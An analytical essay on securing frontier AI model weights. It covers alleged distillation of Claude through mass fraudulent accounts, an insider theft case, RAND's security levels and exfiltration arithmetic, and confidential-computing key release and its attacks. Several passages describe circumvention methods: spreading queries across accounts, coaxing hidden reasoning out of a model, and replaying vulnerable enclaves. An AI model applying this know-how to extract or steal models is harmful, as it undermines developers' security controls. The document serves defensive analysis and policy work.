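Anthropic turns away Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad as well as customers in China, so an identity check would stop all the companies it accused if they identified themselves honestly. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. But an identity check only establishes who opened the account. A reseller can open one in a country where Claude is available, or use a key stolen from a legitimate company.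 One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Large numbers of accounts also weaken any limit on queries. Suppose a provider allows *L* exchanges per account per day, and an imitator wants *Q* exchanges within *T* days. The number of accounts it needs is:

> *n* = *Q* / (*L* × *T*)

Lawfare, citing Anthropic's letter, reports that Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day over 45 days. A daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have forced the imitator to use 640 accounts, and a limit of 100 would have required 6,400. Alibaba allegedly had more than 25,000, so each one needed fewer than 26 exchanges a day on average. A programmer working with a coding agent can easily make more requests than that in a morning. To cut the campaign by nine-tenths without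 closing any accounts, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer to two or three exchanges a day.

Anthropic sets limits per organisation, which doesn't help when one customer pretends to be 25,000 organisations. Spending caps have the same weakness. If each of those accounts had the lowest standard cap of $500 a month, together they could spend $12.5 million a month.

Query limits are still worth having because an imitator has to pay for the identities, phone numbers and payment cards needed to open accounts, and has to replace accounts as the provider closes them. A 45-day campaign that runs 25,000 accounts at a time needs only 25,000 in total if each account lasts the full 45 days, but 225,000 if the provider closes each one after five days. Query limits therefore work better when the provider also detects these accounts quickly.

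To prevent extraction, Carlini and colleagues considered limiting queries per prompt instead of per customer. The attacker needs at least *h* scores for each prompt, so the provider could cap the number of queries with a bias for any one prompt. To stop an attacker from splitting the queries among many accounts, the provider would have to keep a joint record of what all its customers asked, which the team thought would create serious privacy risks. The provider also couldn't base the limit on the model's true hidden size, because the limit would then reveal it.

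### Less detailed answers and detection across accounts

Extraction relies on detailed outputs, such as the probabilities of 100,000 text tokens. Few chatbot users want these, so a provider can withhold them with little loss. Distillation mainly uses the model's answers, which a provider can't withhold without giving up the business.

Hiding a model's full reasoning deprives imitators of some of the most useful training material, while customers still get the answer and a summary. But the translation trick shows that users can sometimes get the model to output the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek reportedly used another workaround, giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. Another model can learn from this reasoning even if it doesn't match what Claude originally did.

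NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. This harms honest customers when the suspicion is wrong. If a provider had a million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to distillers, a detector that caught 80% of distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers would flag 20,000 distillers and 9,750 honest customers. About a third of those receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and they couldn't appeal, as they could against a closed account, because nobody would have told them. The agencies also report that distillers test the quality of answers to spot such countermeasures, so altering answers may fail against the most capable distillers. Closing the account, or asking for stronger proof of identity first, seems fairer.

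Detection across accounts looks more promising than any limit on a single account. One prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes seeing variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. No single account would reveal this pattern, and a distiller that spreads its work over several providers may escape any one company's notice, so both Anthropic and the agencies want companies to share what they find. In April the White House promised to share its own intelligence with them.

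Distillers can make their traffic look more ordinary, and resellers already mix it with requests from unrelated customers. Rerouting real users' requests to Claude is even harder to spot, because the prompts are as varied as any other group's. Detection also often comes after distillers have collected much of the data. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, but MiniMax had still made over 13 million exchanges, and closing its accounts could not retrieve the answers.

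### What an imitator lacks

Someone who steals the weights can compute *f*(*x*; *w*) exactly for any input. An imitator gets an approximation, which is likely to be best on tasks similar to the prompts it collected. If it asked mostly about coding, its model may not have learned much of Claude's medical knowledge. The imitator also needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, and that export controls on those chips therefore limit it. Anthropic has long supported such controls, but its point about training is sound. A thief with stolen weights needs only enough hardware for inference.

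Thieves who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then use all of its knowledge, while an imitator working through the API gets only the answers the service allows. The imitator can still end up with a dangerous model, because skill at ordinary programming carries over to writing malware. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That warning seems right when the imitator keeps only the helpful answers, though it could also train its model to refuse.

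Restricted models are harder to copy through queries. Anthropic warned in its letter that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Only selected organisations may query that model, so an imitator can't simply collect its answers. It would have to develop those abilities using weaker models and its own research, whereas a stolen copy of Mythos would provide them at once.

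The imitator does gain a set of weights that it controls. Kratsios argued in April that companies which build on distillation have "fragile foundations", because detection methods will improve. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that they should have little confidence in their models' reliability. Better detection could slow down the next model by cutting off the supply of new answers, but it wouldn't make an existing model any worse. If the accusation about Kimi K3 is correct, some of Claude Fable 5's capabilities are now in files that anyone may download, and Anthropic has no access token to revoke for people who run them.

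## Employees and intruders who can reach the weights

The companies accused of distilling Claude had to work from its answers because they couldn't access its weights. Some employees of an AI company can access its models' weights, and so can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. In a recent criminal case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his access as an employee to take many secret documents, but not model weights.

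### The case of Linwei Ding

The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* summarises the evidence from Ding's trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began setting up his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

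Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft (Fortune, 2024). In February 2025 a new indictment raised the total to 14, with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. A jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

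Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood. MLex, a legal news service, quotes an earlier order in which the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming.

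On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

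The files in the case described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They were not model weights, so a competitor could use them to design a better machine for training models, but not to run Google's models. It is also unclear whether anyone else used them. Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files.

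None of these accounts describes a break-in. A Justice Department official said that Ding "abused his privileged access", according to The Washington Times (2026). A login check would have correctly identified him as a Google engineer, so a stronger password or a shorter-lived access token would not have stopped him. He broke the rules by what he did with the documents after opening them. To prevent that, a company has to control where its data can go as well as who can read it.

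Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding, because it made a plot with the Chinese government less likely, but it is hardly reassuring for Google, since a careful thief might do better than a disorganised one who kept copying for most of a year. The sentence may not deter many people either, since each theft count carried at most ten years.

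### RAND's 38 ways to reach the weights

RAND tried to list every realistic route to a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and looked for evidence that real attackers had used each method. They identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the company hasn't updated |
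| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the program that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction and distillation |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a building |
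| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a supplier that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

Only a few of these attacks, such as extraction and distillation, work through ordinary requests to a hosted model. The rest don't require a customer's access token. RAND also warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a badly protected server, a thief can take that copy and ignore the defences around the original.

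The experts broadly agreed about ordinary computer attacks. They agreed much less about spying, break-ins and supply chains, which academics rarely study and only a few kinds of attacker attempt. They did agree that insiders were a significant risk. RAND says recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they are. A recruiter might tell an employee who wants more openness in AI that the files are going to a transparency campaign.

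### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each could probably stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions. The budget in each row is for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
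| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime group, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion |

The people, time and budget in the third row describe the cybercrime group. An insider usually has far less money and skill, but starts with access that the group would have to gain.

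RAND's Level 2 covers only attackers who start with no access to the company, so it leaves out insiders. Its measures are mainly good general security practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware login keys and guarded data centres. The whole development team can still reach the weights, and researchers may make copies that nobody tracks. RAND admits that insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

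Insiders appear at level 3 because RAND estimates that stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a well-funded criminal group. The two threats call for partly different measures, and level 3 includes both sets. Many of the measures help against both threats, because an intruder who controls an employee's laptop can do roughly what the employee can do, so restrictions on employees also restrict the intruder.

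This ranking could mislead a company that treats it as a schedule for adding controls. An employee with access can steal the weights without special skill, so the danger exists as soon as the company has valuable weights. RAND generally advises companies to put one level's controls in place before spending on the next, but a company at level 2 could still require two people to approve any copying of the weights without meeting the rest of level 3.

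Each level includes all the measures of those below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### Fewer people, fewer copies and more witnesses

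At level 3, the company keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, on machines that don't also run less secure programs. It may still need separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but employees can't make their own. Central storage makes most of the other controls possible, because a company can't restrict or monitor copies it doesn't know about.

RAND then limits the number of people by how much each kind of access allows:

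- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts how much data can leave.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- Up to 20 may make copies of the weights.

No one has permanent access to the weights, and outside services have no access. The company checks every employee's background and rescreens those with access every six months.

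Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They also agree in advance on the number of copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, such as the program that controls access to the weights. At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing such a change and making it. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over two employees' devices could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

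Logging gets stricter with each level. Level 1 requires only a record of which account opened the weights and when. Level 2 requires a record of every sensitive action, in a log that users can add to but not edit. Level 3 adds people who review samples of this activity and software that looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. A log doesn't prevent theft unless someone reads it in time, but it can deter employees who know about it, and RAND recommends telling them.

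Colleagues can notice behaviour that logs don't record. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure covers only insiders who were caught and convicted, so it probably overstates how often colleagues notice something. It is still a good reason to give employees an easy way to report concerns.

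### Using the weights without copying them

Most employees who work with a model need to use it, but few need to read its weights. RAND therefore wants level 3 companies to put software between employees and the weights, and describes three ways to do this.

In the first arrangement, employees use only services that the security team has checked. For inference, they send text and receive text, much as customers do. For further training, a researcher can send numbers into the model, receive the results of its last layer, then return a correction that the server works back through the model. This calls for caution, because Carlini and colleagues recovered most of a model's last layer from detailed scores. RAND would open the training interface only to trusted researchers.

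The second version lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data they can take out. The third puts the researchers in a room with a computer on which they can examine the weights freely. The company disables the computer's outside connections and stops anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out. The researchers can leave only with what they remember or write down, which is far less data than the weights contain.

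RAND notes that many existing ways of working don't fit any of the three versions of these interfaces because they give the user the full weights. Examples include popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work. A company that adopted level 3 would have to rewrite those tools or move the people who use them into the isolated room.

### How long two terabytes takes to leave

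Weights are much larger than most secrets, which gives the company an advantage. If a file contains *S* bytes and a connection carries *R* bits a second, moving the file takes:

> time in seconds = 8 × *S* / *R*

A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it out of the building would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

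RAND's level 4 goes further and suggests limiting the total data that leaves a protected system in a year to, say, 5% of the size of the weights. The company would enforce this with hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder may be able to change a software limit. For a 2 TB model, 5% is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits a second.

The table compares the full model with a 4-bit version and with 2,000 pages of documents, assuming 1 MB a page.

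| Rate | 2 TB of weights | 500 GB, the same model at 4 bits | 2 GB of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 4.4 hours |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years | About a week |

The second column is safer to rely on, because a thief would probably settle for a 4-bit copy. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size. That allows for 4-bit storage, for the possibility that part of a model is dangerous by itself, and for future improvements in compression. On that assumption, a thief needs to copy only 200 GB, which takes 18.5 days at 1 megabit a second.

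A slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft, but this helps only if the company detects the transfer before it finishes. Ding's uploads went on for about 11 months. In that time, a 1-megabit-per-second connection running continuously could carry about 3.6 TB, more than the whole model. The speed limit therefore has to be paired with monitoring that would detect the transfer within weeks.

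Besides limiting each researcher, a lab also needs to limit the total taken out. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. At that rate, a thief with one account would need almost 42 years to take a 500 GB copy of the weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year. RAND's example of a total limit for this kind of access is 1% of the weights a year, which is only 20 GB for a 2 TB model. The two examples are inconsistent, and the lower limit is the one that would protect the weights.

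### Where the experts disagreed

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost.

A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each person with access has a probability *p* of helping a thief in a given year, willingly or under threat. If there are *n* such people and they act independently, the probability that at least one helps is:

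> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. The table uses 0.1% as an example, and its last column gives the probability that at least two people would help.

| People with access | At least one helps | At least two help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If 1,000 people can reach the weights, the risk is high even if two of them have to cooperate. With 100, requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk more than cutting the number to 20 would. This supports the experts who thought a company could manage without drastic cuts, provided it enforces two-person approval. But the calculation overstates the benefit of that rule, because a foreign intelligence service that knew about it would try to recruit two people, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it properly.

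RAND describes the argument over output limits as heated. Some experts considered the limits extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much disruption to legitimate work. Others said the limits don't work and would severely harm that work.

Both sides may be right about different systems. A text token takes up about four bytes, so a connection limited to 25 kilobits a second can carry nearly 800 tokens a second, enough for about 16 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That is far too few for a data centre with thousands of customers, although a provider could raise the total by treating each server as a separate protected system with its own limit. A research network is easier to restrict, because researchers mostly need to take out results such as test scores and graphs. RAND says choosing the right threshold needs more research.

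Experts disagreed most about governments. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. But they overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which protects the weights while a processor is using them.

### Know-how is harder to protect than weights

Even a very slow connection could have carried the documents Ding took in about a week. RAND's July 2026 report covers secrets of this size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They exclude computing hardware, so Ding's chip designs probably fall outside the definition, but they are similarly hard to protect.

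Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six were new, including former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts rated several feasible even for amateurs, mostly because they rely on mistakes by the company, such as exposed credentials.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it immediately but has only that model. A stolen insight could improve every model the thief builds later, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a thief who takes them may gain some of the company's know-how too.

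Because a company can't keep an idea on one guarded server, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person knows only what their work requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company classifies its documents, bans personal devices and USB drives from sensitive work, monitors data moving between groups and follows strict procedures when employees leave. Several of these measures could have made Ding's copying harder or exposed it sooner.

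At level 4, encryption separates the groups so no single insider can collect a complete set of secrets. Employees may work remotely only from approved places and must report certain relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights and can include on-site living quarters.

AI research often advances when people combine ideas from different teams, so these rules could slow down the work they are supposed to protect. The experts mostly accepted that strong security is necessary and disruptive, but disagreed about when the benefit justified the disruption. A company could protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This seems sensible where the weights are both more dangerous and easier to isolate.

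### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic's reason for the rate limits, like RAND's, was the size of the weights.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, ASL-3 did not aim to stop insiders working for a state or sophisticated insiders, who included people with lasting access to systems that process the weights. The controls may still have made theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that the controls would be enough to stop it. Its promise on insiders was therefore weaker than RAND's level 3, even though several of the measures were the same.

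In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version also moves some security plans into a public roadmap, whose targets are goals rather than firm commitments. That may be more honest about measures nobody yet knows how to build, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

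Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's levels directly, recommending level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. A model could therefore be dangerous enough to need special protection and still get a level that does not cover insider threats. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it protected its weights with access controls, hardened systems, monitoring and controls on outgoing data.

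These descriptions suggest that developers agree on the main tools. Readers can learn less from them about how well the tools work, because companies rarely publish how many people have access, what their output limits are or how often the controls have failed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since exact details could help an attacker, but an outside assessor could check the numbers without publishing them.

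### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

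The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could choose weaker measures than RAND's level 3 and still meet this duty, as long as it described them truthfully and carried them out. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for a company of this size.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one of these incidents only if it results in death or injury. This seems a serious gap, because a warning would be most useful before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people.

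The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the earliest date for the Commission to fine providers.

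The code is more specific than SB 53. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They also agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and review who has access at least every six months. They must also make it harder to copy weights through internal software, for instance by limiting output rates. The code doesn't set a limit on how many people can have access or on the data rate, and signatories may use different measures that achieve the same aims.

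The code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Kimi K3's weights are freely available, so this exemption could already cover many older closed models.

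## Weights that can be decrypted only on approved hardware

Access limits reduce the number of people who can copy a model's weights, but every machine that runs the model still holds a readable copy. Confidential computing is meant to protect that copy even from people who control the machine. The owner stores and ships the weights only in encrypted form, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a processor that can prove which software it is running. Unlike an access token check, the key service's check still restricts use of the weights after a thief has copied the encrypted file, because the thief needs the key to use it.

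### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Companies have long encrypted files on disk and data crossing a network, and RAND asks for both even at its lowest security level. But the server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Let *K* be the decryption key and *C* the encrypted file:

> *C* = Enc(*K*, *w*)
>
> *f*(*x*; *w*) = *f*(*x*; Dec(*K*, *C*))

On an ordinary server, *w* then sits in memory in readable form. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists four parties that might read it there: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), another customer of the same cloud company, or someone with physical access. An intruder who has taken over the operating system can save *w* to a file without touching *C*.

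Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, would remove the need to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for models of this size, so the practical question is where to decrypt the weights and who can read them afterwards.

### How the key reaches the processor

The usual way to restrict decryption to approved hardware is to use an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a machine whose memory the hardware isolates, so that even the operating system can't read it. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch a program run, and it can produce an attestation of the software inside the enclave.

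Anthropic developed its design with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. It works like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts *C* in ordinary cloud storage. A key service holds *K*.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, in an enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it starts. This hash is the measurement, *M*.
3. The loader creates a temporary private key, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key, *p*.
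4. The hardware signs a statement containing *M* and *p*, and the loader sends it to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares *M* with its list of approved software. If both are in order, it encrypts *K* with *p* and sends back the result.
6. The loader recovers *K* with its private key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model.

With *s* as the signature, the key service computes:

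> *Q*(*M*, *p*, *s*) = Enc(*p*, *K*), if *s* is valid and *M* is approved
>
> *Q*(*M*, *p*, *s*) = refusal, otherwise

If an intruder changes the loader so that it writes the weights to a disk, its hash changes and the key service rejects it. If an intruder who controls the network replaces *p* with their own public key, the signature no longer matches because it covers *p*. An intruder who records the reply gets only an encrypted copy of *K* that the enclave alone can decrypt.

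Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting secrets in the loader, because people could find them by taking the program apart, and recommend letting all parties read its source code. They also want a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. The model's owner, the cloud company and the customers can then each confirm that the approved hash belongs to the code they read.

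### Anthropic's small loader

AI models run mostly on specialised chips, so the protection has to cover those as well as the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 can form its own enclave and exchange encrypted data with the main processor. A company that uses other chips, which can't do this, has to send the weights over an unencrypted connection inside the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that this is "not airtight".

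Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how the company was trying to work with both kinds. Most of its inference software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without getting a new measurement approved. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine and behaves like an AI chip, taking encrypted requests from the outside software and returning encrypted results. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires more than one engineer to review the code.

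This division is sensible because a small program is easier to check than a whole inference system. It also makes the review process part of the defence, since a signed program works on decrypted weights. Anthropic called the design early research and did not promise to deploy it. The company still relied on its cloud suppliers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings.

### What each kind of thief gets

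The table assumes that the hardware and the loader work as intended.

| What the thief has | What the thief can get |
|---|---|
| A copy of the encrypted file | Nothing usable without *K* |
| A customer's access token | The model's answers, until someone revokes the token |
| Administrator rights on the inference machine | The encrypted file, the power to stop the service and possibly the model's answers |
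| Power to change the key service's rules | *K*, and so the weights |
| An unencrypted copy left over from training | The weights |

A thief has no realistic chance of guessing a 256-bit *K*, but can keep the encrypted file in case someone later steals *K* or breaks the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The risk falls as the model ages and loses value.

Confidential computing does not stop someone from using a stolen access token. The key service checks the enclave's software but not which customer is sending requests, so the enclave will answer any request that the gateway lets through. Confidential computing also does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

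The enclave makes the biggest difference when an intruder has administrator rights. Those rights are normally enough to copy the weights from an ordinary inference server, but with an enclave they let the intruder read only encrypted memory. However, in Anthropic's design the software outside the enclave may send requests to the loader, so an intruder there could probably use the model without going through the gateway's filters or billing. As a possible remedy, Anthropic mentions making the loader refuse any request that lacks a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful use. The loader's server could also limit outgoing data, as RAND suggests for machines that hold weights. Even without these additions, the intruder would lose access to the model once the company removed the intruder from the machine.

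A measurement identifies the software but not the owner of the machine. A thief could copy *C*, buy a genuine processor, start the approved loader on it and request the key. If the key service checked only *M* and the signature, it would send *K*. The thief still couldn't read the weights, but could run the model in their own building and spend as long as they liked attacking the hardware. The key service therefore also has to check the machine against a list of approved ones, or at least refuse requests from outside the model owner's network.

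### Lending weights to a customer

An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the Miqu model. If the customer had held only an encrypted copy, which had to be decrypted in an approved enclave, the employee would have had no usable weights to post.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, is trying to standardise this way of lending weights to customers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's Weight Custody Manifest, a signed list of the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", whereas most confidential AI products protect the customer.

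The exchange is similar to Anthropic's, but it adds a single-use challenge. The key service sends the challenge first, and the processor has to include it in the signed statement, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded attestation. The service also checks whether the chip's certificates have been revoked and, where the owner requires it, requests a separate attestation from the AI chip.

The owner can withdraw access later, which Meta and Mistral couldn't do. But refusing to release *K* again only takes effect when an enclave restarts. Until then, an enclave that already holds the decrypted weights could keep running, unless the loader has to renew its permission at intervals. I would treat this renewal as essential here, because the owner can't see whether a customer has disconnected the machine from the network.

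The standard was still a developer preview in September 2026. Its public test suite has 91 checks, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing them is evidence that the program follows its own rules, but little evidence of how it behaves on a real server. OPAQUE reports running the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which is better evidence, though it comes from the company promoting the standard.

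### Flaws in the approved software

An attestation can show that a machine is running the approved program, but not that the program is safe. If the loader has a bug in how it reads requests, an attacker might send a malformed request that makes it run their instructions inside the enclave. The measurement would still match the approved value, because it records the software as it was at startup.

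The loader also depends on other people's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a common toolkit for running models, among the components whose flaws could expose the weights. They recommend removing everything the loader doesn't need. They also warn that an intruder on the computer that builds the loader could add malicious code before anyone computes the approved hash. A reproducible build helps if someone else repeats the build and compares the results.

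Attackers can still exploit a bug after it has been fixed if the key service accepts the old version of the loader. They can start that version themselves, present its genuine attestation, receive *K* and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent it, someone has to remove the old measurement from the approved list after every fix. The service must also refuse enclaves running in debug mode, which lets an administrator look inside.

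### Who controls the key service

The easiest choice is the key service of the cloud company that runs the model, since it may already be able to check enclaves. This can fail, however. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key's rules to allow themselves to decrypt the weights, all without touching the enclave. All the protection then depends on one account, and the LLMjacking cases show that companies often lose cloud credentials.

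The owner can instead run a key service on its own machines. The cloud company then has no control over the key, but the owner has to secure the service, connect to it safely and write the code that checks attestations. A mistake in that code could release *K* to a fake enclave.

A third option is to create the key inside an enclave and never let it out. RAND requires this for its level 4. Some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose everything in memory when they restart, so an owner who used one would need to keep an enclave running all the time to preserve the key.

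Wherever the service runs, the owner can keep it offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the model. This seems practical for a dangerous model that runs on the same few servers for weeks. It would be harder for a popular chatbot whose provider adds and removes servers throughout the day. I think requiring two people to approve any change to the rules is the more generally useful precaution, because editing the rules is the easiest way to attack the design.

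### Physical attacks

The key service accepts any statement signed with the processor's signing key, so its security depends on nobody having extracted that key. Someone who had the signing key could sign a false statement that the approved loader was running and receive *K* on an ordinary computer. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker made it.

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that defeat these protections on widely sold processors when the attacker has physical access to the server. OPAQUE refers its users to such research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. A chip maker can revoke a stolen signing key once it learns of the theft, but by then the attacker may have decrypted the weights.

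The danger depends on who can physically reach the machine. A hacker working from another country can't open the case. A dishonest technician at a data centre might, though guards and cameras make it harder. A customer who keeps the server in its own building has as long as it likes to tamper with it. Confidential computing is therefore weakest when the customer houses the server, which is the arrangement OPAQUE's standard is designed for. It would probably still stop a careless or impulsive employee like the one in the Miqu case, but I wouldn't rely on it to keep a very dangerous model from a government that had the server.

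### How much speed it costs

Encrypting data on its way between chips takes time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that H100s processed 4% to 8% less text in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank with larger inputs and more simultaneous requests.

Two teams published newer measurements in 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports measurements from a machine with one H100, rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 processors. The table gives the loss in text tokens per second, except in the last row, which covers training.

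| Model | Processors | Date | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | July 2026 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | July 2026 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | June 2026 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | One B200 | June 2026 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
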